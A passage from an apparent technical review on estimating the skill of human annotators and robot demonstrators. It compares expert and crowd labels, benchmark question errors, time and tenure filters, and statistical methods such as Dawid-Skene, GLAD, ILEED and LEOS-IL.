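The numbers are correlations. A single expert was better than a single non-expert on every rating, but on average it took only four non-experts to match an expert. The experts disagreed with each other a good deal, especially about anger and surprise.

Averaging works because people's individual errors partly cancel. If one non-expert has a correlation of $r$ with the experts, and any two non-experts have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the average of $k$ non-experts has a correlation of

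$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

The results for one and ten people imply that $\rho$ is about 0.37 for anger. With that value, the formula predicts 0.536 for two people, which is what Snow and colleagues measured. For fear, $\rho$ is about 0.30, so it should take about 15 non-experts to match one expert. The correlation for fear can't rise above $r/\sqrt{\rho}$, or about 0.77, no matter how many people rate it, because averaging doesn't remove errors that the non-experts share.

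This design treats the expert labels as correct, but some are wrong. In another task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority disagreed with the expert label on only one passage, by nine votes to one. The expert label was wrong, because it classified the Egyptian president, who was visiting Libya, as the head of a company.

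### Models trained on expert and non-expert labels

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple model on the headline ratings. It gave each word the average rating of the training headlines that contained it, then scored a new headline by averaging the scores of its words. They trained it on 100 headlines, using either one expert's ratings or those of non-experts, and tested it on 900 others.

When the model was trained on one expert's ratings, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.122 with the other experts' ratings. The correlation was 0.137 when it was trained on one non-expert rating per headline, and 0.191 with ten. Training on single non-expert ratings produced a better model than training on one expert's ratings on five of the seven measures, including fear, which even ten non-experts had rated less accurately than an expert.

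So the more accurate ratings had slightly less training value. Snow and colleagues suggest that every annotator, including experts, has a strong bias. One expert's bias affects all 100 headlines, whereas a set of non-expert ratings can come from several workers whose biases differ. The evidence is fairly weak because all the models were poor and the data were ratings rather than demonstrations.

There seem to be few experiments, if any, that fine-tune one language model on senior annotators' answers and another on junior annotators' answers to the same prompts. The nearest equivalent for demonstrations is the RoboMimic comparison, where experienced operators' data produced better policies but the other operators' data still helped some policies. Experience there meant practice with the robot itself, which measures skill much more directly than a job title does.

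### Errors in questions written by experts

Recent audits of language-model benchmarks show how often people with strong credentials make mistakes. These benchmarks are used for testing, but a benchmark question with a reference answer has the same form as a fine-tuning example.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in many subjects. The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. A revision doesn't always mean the answer was wrong, because the reviewers also corrected explanations and notation. The uncertain questions include some that experts couldn't agree on and others that needed knowledge the reviewers lacked.

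Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers check physics questions from their own subfields. Of the 202 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they checked only the 98 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The question or reference answer was at fault in 86 of these, the automatic grader in 4 and the model in 8. At least 86 of the 202 questions (43%) were therefore defective. The checkers also found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which was written by researchers in condensed-matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 they checked from CritPt, which covers most areas of physics.

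Some of the faults were omissions that a specialist could easily overlook. One CritPt question required the energy of a magnetic system but did not specify which of two spin conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. A physicist who always uses the same convention may not notice that the answer depends on it.

These rates probably overstate how often experts make mistakes in ordinary work. Some difficult benchmarks accept only questions that current models do badly on, which also selects for questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose experts write wrong reference answers for 5% of questions, and a model solves 80% of the other questions but never gives the same wrong answer as the expert. Out of every 100 questions, the model is marked wrong on 19 with correct reference answers and on all 5 with wrong ones. A benchmark that keeps only those 24 questions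 has an error rate of 21%.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark with such a rule, under which at most three of five models could answer a question correctly. Contributors also had to write out a full solution, which in several cases exposed a mistake in the original question. Discussion with other contributors led to further corrections. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, withheld 21 of its 380 questions from scoring after members of the group that wrote the questions reviewed some of the ones with the most extreme results. Together, these cases suggest that requiring a worked solution and a second reader catches errors that a contributor's credentials don't prevent.

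Credentials have some value for writing questions. *BenchMarker* (2026), an automatic tool for checking multiple-choice benchmarks, detected fewer writing flaws in questions that educators wrote for student exams than in questions from crowdworkers or programs. Teaching experience probably matters as much as subject knowledge here.

### Years in practice

The best evidence on long professional experience comes from medicine. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations that compared doctors' performance with their age or years in practice. In 45, more experienced doctors did worse on some or all measures. Only two found that performance on any measure improved with experience without later declining.

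| What the evaluations measured | Evaluations | Worse with experience on some or all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Choice of treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' health outcomes | 7 | 4 |

The decline is clearest in knowledge, which matters a great deal for written answers. In one survey of 1,211 doctors, specialists knew more than generalists about treating heart attacks. After adjustment for specialty, doctors under 40 were more likely than older doctors to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited, such as lidocaine given as a precaution. A dataset builder who wanted medical answers would therefore have done well to require the specialty but not seniority.

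Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors learn most of their methods during training and don't always update them. The pattern could also be generational, because younger doctors trained when evidence-based medicine was already common. In that case, today's young doctors may not decline in the same way. In line with the review, a more recent study of primary care for mothers and children found that doctors under 35, or with less than ten years in their clinics, scored better on knowledge than older or more experienced colleagues.

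The evidence about patient outcomes is less certain. The strongest study covered 39,007 heart attack patients and estimated that mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor's graduation, but the standard error was 0.27%, so the result is borderline. The studies mostly measured knowledge and adherence to guidelines. Choudhry and colleagues point out that older doctors may have better judgement in complex cases or be more humane, and that nobody had tested this rigorously. Annotators who write advice for frightened patients also need those qualities.

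### Tenure and approval ratings on a platform

Years in a profession differ from practice at one repetitive task. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Hata, Krishna and colleagues analysed about nine million Mechanical Turk annotations, including more than five million image descriptions from 2,674 workers over nine months. They focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks of one kind.

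Accuracy hardly changed over a worker's time on a task. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's questions and answers. But workers got faster, with the time per check falling from 4.5 seconds to 3.4.

Their writing also became more repetitive. The share of distinct pairs of neighbouring words fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. A few workers ended up writing sentences so general that they fitted almost any image. Such sentences would pass a check for correctness, but they reduce coverage. Hata and colleagues didn't record how long descriptions took, though they expect that people sped up there too. If so, a filter that kept the fastest work would favour later, more repetitive descriptions.

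A separate experiment tested whether stricter standards make people more careful. The researchers randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a required accuracy of 70% or 96%, and told only some of them their current score and the threshold. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, and neither the threshold nor the feedback had a significant effect on it. The high threshold mainly caused people to leave. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped after falling below it.

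Since workers are so consistent, a short trial is a good guide to their later work. A worker's average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for assuming that everyone was average. A trial is therefore more informative than how long someone has worked on the task. However, all these workers had approval ratings of at least 95%, and the tasks took only a few minutes, whereas work such as writing a legal argument may improve more with practice.

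An approval rating is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. Two experiments from 2014 tested whether it predicts the quality of survey answers on Mechanical Turk. In one, 458 workers had ratings above 95% and 236 had lower ratings. Among those given questions designed to catch inattention, 2.6% of high-rated workers failed at least one, compared with 33.9% of low-rated workers. One question asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television, and 16.4% of low-rated workers said yes. High-rated workers' answers were also more consistent.

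The other experiment recruited 537 workers with high ratings and gave most of them new, less familiar attention checks. Of those who had completed more than 500 tasks, 80.3% passed every check, compared with 70.9% of those who had completed fewer than 100. The researchers also tried to recruit low-rated workers but found only about thirty in ten days, even after raising the pay. A rating cutoff that nearly everyone meets can exclude the worst workers but can't rank the rest.

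Both experiments measured attention rather than skill. *Instrumenting the Crowd* (Rzeszotarski and Kittur, 2011) points out that a worker can also protect a high rating by choosing tasks that clients seldom reject.

### Fast readers and people who didn't read

The usual time filter for annotation removes the fastest work, because reading takes a minimum amount of time, whereas the one for robot demonstrations removes the slowest. A fairly quick reader needs about 100 seconds to read two answers totaling 400 words, so an annotator who chooses between them after 15 seconds can't have read both. A time under 100 seconds may come from a specialist who found a decisive error in the second line, or from a careless annotator who skipped the second half.

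Suppose 100 annotators each compare the same number of pairs, and the builder later learns how often they chose correctly.

| Group | People | Time per pair | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't read | 10 | 15 seconds | 50% |
| Fast and skilled | 20 | 90 seconds | 95% |
| Fast and careless | 20 | 90 seconds | 65% |
| Ordinary | 50 | 180 seconds | 80% |

Without a filter, 77% of the choices are correct. A minimum of 30 seconds removes the people who didn't read and raises average accuracy to 80%. Raising the minimum to 120 seconds also removes both 90-second groups, another 40 people including all of the best ones, but average accuracy stays at 80%.

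A time cut-off can't separate fast, skilled annotators from fast, careless ones, but a short test can. If each person answers ten questions with known answers and needs at least eight correct, about 99% of the skilled annotators and 26% of the careless ones pass. The next section covers statistical methods that estimate skill from fewer known answers.

Rzeszotarski and Kittur tried to learn more from how people work. Their program recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, pauses and switches to other windows while Mechanical Turk workers did three tasks. In one task, workers had to tick the nouns in a list of 40 words, and 21 people submitted 185 forms. The average form was 83% correct, but a blank one would have scored 73%, so many people had clearly made little effort.

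The researchers counted a form as a pass if it was at least 80% correct, and 63% of forms passed. A model using clicks, boxes ticked and a time measure predicted whether a form passed with 83.2% accuracy. Without the clicks and ticks, which are closely related to the answers, a model using scrolling, mouse movement and time reached 78.3%.

In the second task, people wrote keywords for images. A model that used only the number of different characters typed and the total time identified cheating with 93.0% accuracy, compared with 85% for assuming that nobody cheated. The third task was a reading test, where someone can scroll through a passage normally and still misunderstand it. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.26.

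Rzeszotarski and Kittur didn't test completion time alone, so their results don't show how much the detailed records improve on it. They found that the completion times Mechanical Turk reports are unreliable, because workers often accept a task and leave it open while they finish another. On the noun task, which took 73 seconds on average, the reported time was off by an average of 21 seconds.

A worker's identity was far more useful than their behaviour for predicting accuracy. For the noun task, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.33 when the model used only behaviour and at 0.89 when it also used identity. This fits the consistency that Hata and colleagues found, but identity helps only if the builder has already checked some of that worker's earlier work.

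### Newcomers and minority judgements

A seniority filter can remove useful points of view along with bad work. Suppose a beginner asks why a program sometimes gives the wrong total, and the answer is "You have a race condition; use a lock." A senior programmer may give this full marks because it is correct and brief, but the beginner can't use it, having never heard of a race condition or a lock. Strong teacher models leave out steps in much the same way, and an all-expert panel is unlikely to notice the gaps.

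Requiring a large number of completed tasks has a similar effect. *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci, 2014) found that researchers are too quick to exclude participants, and that crowdworkers often take part in several related experiments, so they may recognise a test that is supposed to be new to them. Someone who has graded thousands of chatbot answers may likewise have learned what graders are supposed to prefer, and may no longer react as an ordinary user would.

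Long-serving workers can also differ from the rest in age and gender. Hata and colleagues surveyed people who had done at least 100 tasks and found a higher share of women and older people than in the workforce as a whole. If these workers judge some answers differently, selecting for seniority changes the labels even when everyone works carefully.

Suppose 20% of all annotators speak a dialect and would recognise that a certain answer mocks it, but only 5% of senior annotators do. A random panel of five has a 67% chance of including at least one such person, compared with 23% for a panel of five senior annotators. Even when a panel includes one, a majority vote would discard that person's judgement, so the builder also has to keep individual labels.

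### Questions that need a specialist

Some work can be judged only by people with the right training. Adding more non-experts helps when most of them are right and their errors are independent. If each of eleven people has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if a common misconception, such as belief in an outdated treatment, lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse.

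The physics audit shows how narrow the necessary training can be. Ansari and colleagues left 14 of CritPt's 70 questions unchecked because they had too few people with the right expertise, although their team included many physicists. The relevant expertise isn't always academic. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a native Thai speaker reviewed ThaiExam and found many questions with cultural bias or ambiguous wording, which people without that background often can't see.

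This is an argument for choosing annotators who know the subject, whether or not they are senior. Graduate researchers helped find the errors in the physics benchmarks, and the younger doctors in the medical studies often had more current knowledge. A builder with a small budget could ask one specialist whether an answer is correct and several newcomers whether they understood it, and store the two kinds of judgement separately.

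## Estimating each demonstrator's skills from the data

When several people have answered the same questions, a builder can estimate how good each of them is from the answers alone, without an answer key or outside information such as job titles, tenure and approval rates. The estimates for one person can differ by type of question. Statisticians worked out the basic method for medical records in the 1970s, and robotics researchers have since tried to apply the idea to demonstrations.

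### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to combine patient records taken by several doctors who sometimes disagreed. In their model, each item $i$ has an unknown true label $z_i$, and each category $k$ has a prevalence $\pi_k$, the share of items in it. Each annotator $j$ has an error table whose entry $\theta_j(k,l)$ is the probability that the annotator answers $l$ when the truth is $k$.

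Nobody knows the true labels or the error tables, so the method alternates between them, usually starting from a majority vote:

1. Hold the error tables fixed and calculate how probable each true label is, given the answers $y_{ij}$ that item $i$ received:

$$P(z_i=k)\ \propto\ \pi_k\prod_j \theta_j(k,\,y_{ij})$$

2. Hold those probabilities fixed and recount each annotator's errors. An item that is 80% likely to belong to category 1 counts as 0.8 of an item in that category. Update the prevalences in the same way.

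The two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an example with two categories, which make up 20% and 80% of the items. Two annotators choose category 1 and one chooses category 2. The first two answer 1 for 40% and 30% of the items whose true category is 2, while the third answers 2 for only 10% of the items whose true category is 1. The formula gives category 2 a probability of 89%, against the majority vote. This is partly because category 2 is more common, but it would still have a probability of 66% if the categories were equally common.

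Error tables also discount answers from people who don't look at the items. Someone who answers "category 1" 90% of the time, whatever the truth, will often be right if category 1 is common. But their answers multiply each category's likelihood by the same number, so they don't affect the result.

It may seem odd that accuracy can be estimated without any correct answers. The information comes from how often people agree. Take a yes-no task in which annotator $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and everyone's errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a_{ij}$ satisfies

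$$2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

Suppose X and Y agree on 74% of items, X and Z on 58%, and Y and Z on 56%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two values that involve X and dividing by the third gives $(2p_X-1)^2=0.64$, so X is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Y and 60% for Z.

The square root also has a negative solution, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 60%. The builder therefore has to assume that people are mostly right or check a few items.

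### How much each vote should count

A simpler version of the model gives each annotator a single accuracy instead of a table. On a yes-no task with both answers equally common, step 1 becomes a weighted vote, in which an annotator with accuracy $p$ adds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the side they chose. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) uses this version for image labels and estimates the accuracies from a small set of expert answers. It also chooses which images to label next.

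| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 |

With log-odds weights, one annotator with 90% accuracy (weight 2.20) outvotes five with 60% accuracy (combined weight 2.03). An annotator with 20% accuracy is as informative as one with 80% accuracy, because their "yes" is good evidence for "no". An accuracy filter would throw this annotator's answers away. Reversing answers only works for labels, because a bad essay can't be reversed to get a good one.

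### A specialist with a lower average

Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time on topic A but only 55% on topic B, and another is right 78% of the time on each. The questions are split evenly between the two topics. The weights are in brackets.

| | Topic A | Topic B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95% (2.94) | 55% (0.20) | 75% (1.10) |
| Generalist | 78% (1.27) | 78% (1.27) | 78% (1.27) |

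Keeping only the person with the higher average accuracy excludes the specialist and gets 78% of the labels right. Using the specialist on topic A and the generalist on topic B would get 86.5% right.

Keeping both people but giving each a single weight doesn't help. Whenever they disagree, the generalist's weight of 1.27 overrides the specialist's 1.10, even on topic A, where the specialist is right in 84% of their disagreements. Filtering written demonstrations by the author's average grade would cause the same problem by removing the best answers on topic A.

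### Difficult images and different ideas of a duck

Some questions are harder than others for everybody. GLAD, a model from 2009, allows for this by giving each annotator an ability $\alpha_i$ and each image an easiness $\beta_j$. The log-odds of a correct label are

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\alpha_i\,\beta_j$$

The left-hand side is the voting weight from before, so a person's vote now counts for more on easy images than on hard ones. Someone with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an image with an easiness of 2, but only 60% of the time when the easiness is 0.2. Someone with a negative ability tends to give the opposite of the right answer.

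Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, tested GLAD on simulated labels for 1,000 images, half of them hard. It got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. (The paper puts the ratio of good to bad labellers at 25 to 1, but with so many good labellers a majority vote would make almost no mistakes. An error rate of 11.2% fits a ratio of 1 to 25.)

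In another test, 20 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, which engages a muscle around the eyes. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, while majority voting matched them on 71.9%, or ten fewer. Answering "no" every time would have matched them on 64%.

GLAD still puts everyone on a single scale of ability. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, describe each image by a few numbers instead, which might correspond to features such as beak shape or neck length. Each annotator has a weight for each feature and a threshold for saying yes:

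$$P(\text{yes})=\Phi(\langle w_j,x_i\rangle-\tau_j)$$

Here $x_i$ describes the image, $w_j$ and $\tau_j$ describe the annotator, and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A large $w_j$ means that the annotator is consistent, and its direction shows which features they rely on. The model infers $x_i$, $w_j$ and $\tau_j$ from yes-no answers, without using the images themselves.

In one test, 40 workers per image said whether they could see a duck in each of 240 photographs. The photographs showed ducks, geese, grebes or scenes without a visible bird. The model found three main groups of workers. One accepted only ducks, another also accepted grebes, and the last accepted geese as well. The model got 75.4% of the labels right, compared with 68.3% for majority voting and 60.4% for GLAD. GLAD has no way to represent a person who applies the label "duck" too broadly, and it did only slightly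 better than answering "no" to every image, which would have scored 58.3%.

In another test, the researchers told some workers to sort invented creatures by height and others to sort them by colour. The model separated the two groups. It also found a few people who had reversed their labels because the colour instructions were ambiguous, and it corrected for the reversal.

### Expertise that changes from state to state

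Robot demonstrations are harder to compare than labels. Two annotators can look at the same photograph, but two operators almost never bring a robot arm to exactly the same position, and several different movements may be right. ILEED, a method from 2022, therefore learns a policy and the operators' expertise together. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give the expertise of demonstrator $i$ in state $s$ as

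$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma(\langle f(s),\omega_i\rangle)$$

The vector $f(s)$ describes which skills the state calls for, $\omega_i$ describes how good the demonstrator is at each, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. One person can then be an expert at washing dishes and a beginner at vacuuming. When there is a fixed list of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the model assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\rho$ and otherwise picks at random:

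$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

For continuous robot movements, it assumes that less skilled people have the same average action but a larger variance, $\sigma^2/\rho$ instead of $\sigma^2$. If the policy outputs a single bell curve, the loss on one action is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\rho\,(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\rho$$

so the estimated expertise acts as a weight on the squared error. This is close to the weighting by reliability in the first section, which beat filtering when the variances were known. Here the method has to estimate them. The second term stops it from lowering the loss by declaring everyone incompetent.

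The best evidence for expertise that varies by state comes from a simulation with three small puzzles in a row. Each of three demonstrators was an expert at a different puzzle and acted mostly at random in the other two. When they acted correctly only 10% of the time outside their specialty, the best demonstrator scored 0.58 and ILEED's policy scored 0.80, because it combined the three specialties. When all three were experts at everything, ILEED scored 0.89 and the demonstrators 0.94, so looking for differences that don't exist lowers the score slightly.

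The human data came from six graded operators performing RoboMimic's square-nut task. Beliaev and colleagues found that letting expertise vary by state did not improve results there, so they gave each operator a single expertise score. The table compares success rates, in percent, with those of the recurrent policy in Mandlekar and colleagues' original study.

| Operators in the data | Recurrent cloning | ILEED | Gain |
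|---|---|---|---|
| Worse only | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
| Okay only | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Better only | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| Everyone | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |

The average rises from 61.6% to 66.4%, but the gains are largest for pairs of operators with the same grade and vanish when all six operators are included. ILEED should help most when operators differ most, so some of the improvement may come from another part of the method. It may also come from differences between the two studies, since Beliaev and colleagues copied the baseline numbers instead of rerunning the baselines.

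They also sorted online chess players into five groups by rating and estimated each group's expertise from its endgames. The estimates rose steadily from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9329 for the strongest. This result is encouraging, but each group pooled many games, so it doesn't show that the method can rate one person from a few dozen demonstrations.

### Learning from quality labels

Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning to Discern* that expertise can't be estimated reliably without outside information about quality, because equally good people can behave very differently. Their method starts from demonstrations that someone has labelled good, okay or bad. It cuts them into short segments, adds each segment's position in the task, and trains a network to score segments from better demonstrations higher. A new demonstration's rating depends on how many of its segments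 look good.

They tested this on the square-nut task by labelling half of the 300 demonstrations and choosing 50 from the other half. When the same six operators had recorded both halves, 43 of the 50 chosen demonstrations came from the best operators. A policy trained on these and the 50 best labelled demonstrations succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 54% with ILEED's choices and 44% with random ones. The comparison is uneven because ILEED had no labels. The test is also easier than it looks, because RoboMimic's labels are the operators' grades, and a builder who knew who had recorded each demonstration could have looked up its label.

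The harder test used different operators in the two halves. The method chose 39 good demonstrations out of 50, and the policy succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 20% for random selection and 46% for perfect selection. On a real robot, the method raised the success rate at stacking cubes from 50% to 80%, though with only ten trials.

### Correcting a person's habits

All of these methods reduce the influence of poor demonstrators. MIND MELD is instead designed to fix their errors, much as Dawid-Skene uses the labels of a consistently wrong annotator. If someone always turns a steering wheel 20% too little, multiplying their corrections by 1.25 makes them right.

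In *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), people watched a simulated car drive and turned a steering wheel to correct it. Everyone first corrected a set of recorded drives for which a planning program had worked out the right steering. A network learned from 76 people's corrections how human steering differs from the right steering, with a short code for each person. These codes correlated with whether people steered too much or too little (−0.47) and whether they reacted early or late (0.49).

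The researchers then recruited 42 new people. The network's adjustments brought their corrections 37.6% closer to the right answers on the recorded drives. On a new course, cars trained on adjusted corrections reached the goal 2.1 times as often as cars trained on raw ones with DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that a policy reaches. Nearly all the participants were young students. The adjustment method assumes that people's habits carry over from one task to the next and stay the same over time. It also needs practice tasks with known right answers, which are easier to produce for steering than for folding a shirt.

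### Newer methods and human data

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduce LEOS-IL, the most direct recent successor to ILEED, in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They assume that each demonstrator mixes actions from one good policy and one poor policy, in unknown proportions. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. If demonstrator P follows the good policy 90% of the time and demonstrator Q 10% of the time, and both supply equal amounts of data, an action that only the good policy produces came from P with 90% probability. If the proportions are known, the classifier's predictions therefore show which actions are good. LEOS-IL estimates the proportions in alternating steps, much like Dawid-Skene.

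On four simulated walking and swimming robots, with proportions from 10% to 90%, the method sorted at least 99.9% of the actions correctly. Policies trained with it earned at least twice the reward of those from any competing method that used the mixed data. ILEED did about as well as plain cloning, slightly better in five of eight comparisons and worse in three. Unlike ILEED and cloning, LEOS-IL had the advantage of practising in the simulator.

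However, Pan and colleagues made all six demonstrators by mixing the actions of two trained policies rather than by recording people, and the method assumes exactly this kind of mixture. When the proportions were all between 5% and 15%, only 43% to 79% of the actions that the method first labelled good were actually good, although practice in the simulator corrected many of these mistakes. The method can also swap the good and bad labels, as in the second solution in the agreement example, so an expert has to check at least one action. It restarts whenever its estimates for different people are nearly equal, so it would reject the right answer for a group of equally skilled operators.

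Other recent work scores the recordings without modelling the people. In *RoboDrop*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) check a small set of demonstrations by hand, then test whether each new one would change the policy in the same direction as checked examples from a similar moment in the task. With data from non-experts on a real robot, this filter raised the success rate from 35.0% to 67.5%. On human demonstrations in simulation, it ranked a skilled person's demonstration above a less skilled person's 88.3% of the time, averaged over four tasks. In Bassi's measurements, ranking by duration did better than that on both Can and Square. The tasks aren't all the same, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that duration is easy to beat for recognising skill. RoboDrop should have a clearer advantage with faults that don't affect duration, such as camera images that are out of sync with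 the actions.

### When agreement misleads

Methods that learn from agreement overrate people who make the same mistakes. Suppose two annotators learned from the same outdated textbook and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. A third works independently and is right 90% of the time. The pair agree with each other on every item and with the third person on 66%. The agreement formula rates the pair as 100% accurate and the third person, the best of the three, as 66% accurate. Similarly, if all of a company's robot operators pause before a grasp because they share a slow connection, ILEED will treat the pause as part of the best policy.

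ILEED can give an operator a low expertise score for using a rare but valid style. Suppose six operators steer around an obstacle, five always on the left and one always on the right. One way to fit this data is to treat all six as experts following a policy that goes left five times out of six, which gives an average log-probability of −0.45. Another is to treat always going left as the best policy and the sixth operator as picking a side at random, which gives −0.12. The second fit is better, so the sixth operator gets an expertise of zero despite never making a mistake. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) similarly distinguishes demonstrations that harm a policy from those that merely look unusual.

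Detailed estimates also need a lot of data about each person. Someone whose true accuracy is 78% will often score from 69% to 87% on 20 questions. A builder who divides 200 answers per person among ten topics has 20 per topic, and will mistake some lucky generalists for specialists. Pulling each topic score towards the person's overall average, as with the forum votes, reduces these errors.

Dawid-Skene can't compare written answers directly, because two good replies to a request for advice may have hardly a sentence in common. It can combine people's judgements of which reply is better, but it then assumes that one reply is better for everyone. In the previous section's example of an answer that mocks a dialect, the model would count the one annotator who notices as making an error. A model with several dimensions could separate the two groups of annotators but couldn't determine which group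 to believe, whereas the researchers in the duck example could check the answers by looking up the species.

### The price of a better estimate

| Method | What the builder has to supply | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration time | Nothing | Sorting a list |
| Dawid-Skene, GLAD | Several people's labels for each item | About ten minutes for a million images, for GLAD |
| ILEED | Who recorded each demonstration | Learning expertise along with the policy |
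| Learning to Discern | Quality labels, for 150 demonstrations in the main test | Training a separate scoring network |
| MIND MELD | Practice tasks with known answers | A calibration session for every new person |
| LEOS-IL | Who recorded each demonstration, and an expert check | Practice in a simulator, sometimes several restarts |
| RoboDrop | A small set of checked demonstrations | One extra pass of training |

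Estimating labelers' skills takes little computation, but it requires several people to label the same items, which is expensive. If five people label every item, the same budget covers a fifth as many items. That can be worthwhile for a test set or for judging answers, but few builders will pay five people to answer the same prompt to find out who writes best.

For robots, the closest thing to a fair comparison of computing time is *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of RoboMimic's six operators. It trained diffusion policies on demonstrations selected by several methods, including duration and CUPID, the influence method. Scoring with CUPID took 36 hours of GPU time. The table shows success rates on the square-nut task, where training on all the demonstrations gave 79.7%.

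| Share kept | Random | Shortest | CUPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| 50% | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.2% |
| 75% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% |

Keeping the shortest half was significantly better than keeping a random half. No selection was significantly better than keeping everything, though the results don't rule out a gain of a few points. The study also largely settles the earlier question about spectral power, at least for this dataset. When half the demonstrations were kept, selecting by spectral power and selecting by duration gave the same 150 square-nut demonstrations.

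Xu and colleagues didn't test ILEED or Learning to Discern, so nobody has shown that estimates of personal skill beat a stopwatch on this data. The selections themselves offer a hint. When Learning to Discern chose among unfamiliar operators, 78% of its picks came from the best ones. Of the shortest quarter of the demonstrations in Xu and colleagues' study, 80% did, with no labels at all. (Taking a quarter is slightly easier than taking a third, as Learning to Discern had to.)

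Even if we knew every operator's grade, much of the difference in policy performance would remain unexplained. Two of the study's diversity-based selections contained the same number of demonstrations from each grade, but the policies trained on them succeeded 47% and 58% of the time.

How researchers test a policy can matter as much as how they choose its data. In one comparison, keeping the shortest 75% of the demonstrations raised the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. Xu and colleagues then changed which saved version of each policy they reported, the number of test runs and the random seed for testing. With the same three training seeds, the success rate was 79.5% with the shortest 75% and 80.5% with the full set. ILEED's gains on human data, also averaged over three runs, were all smaller than that initial ten-point gain.
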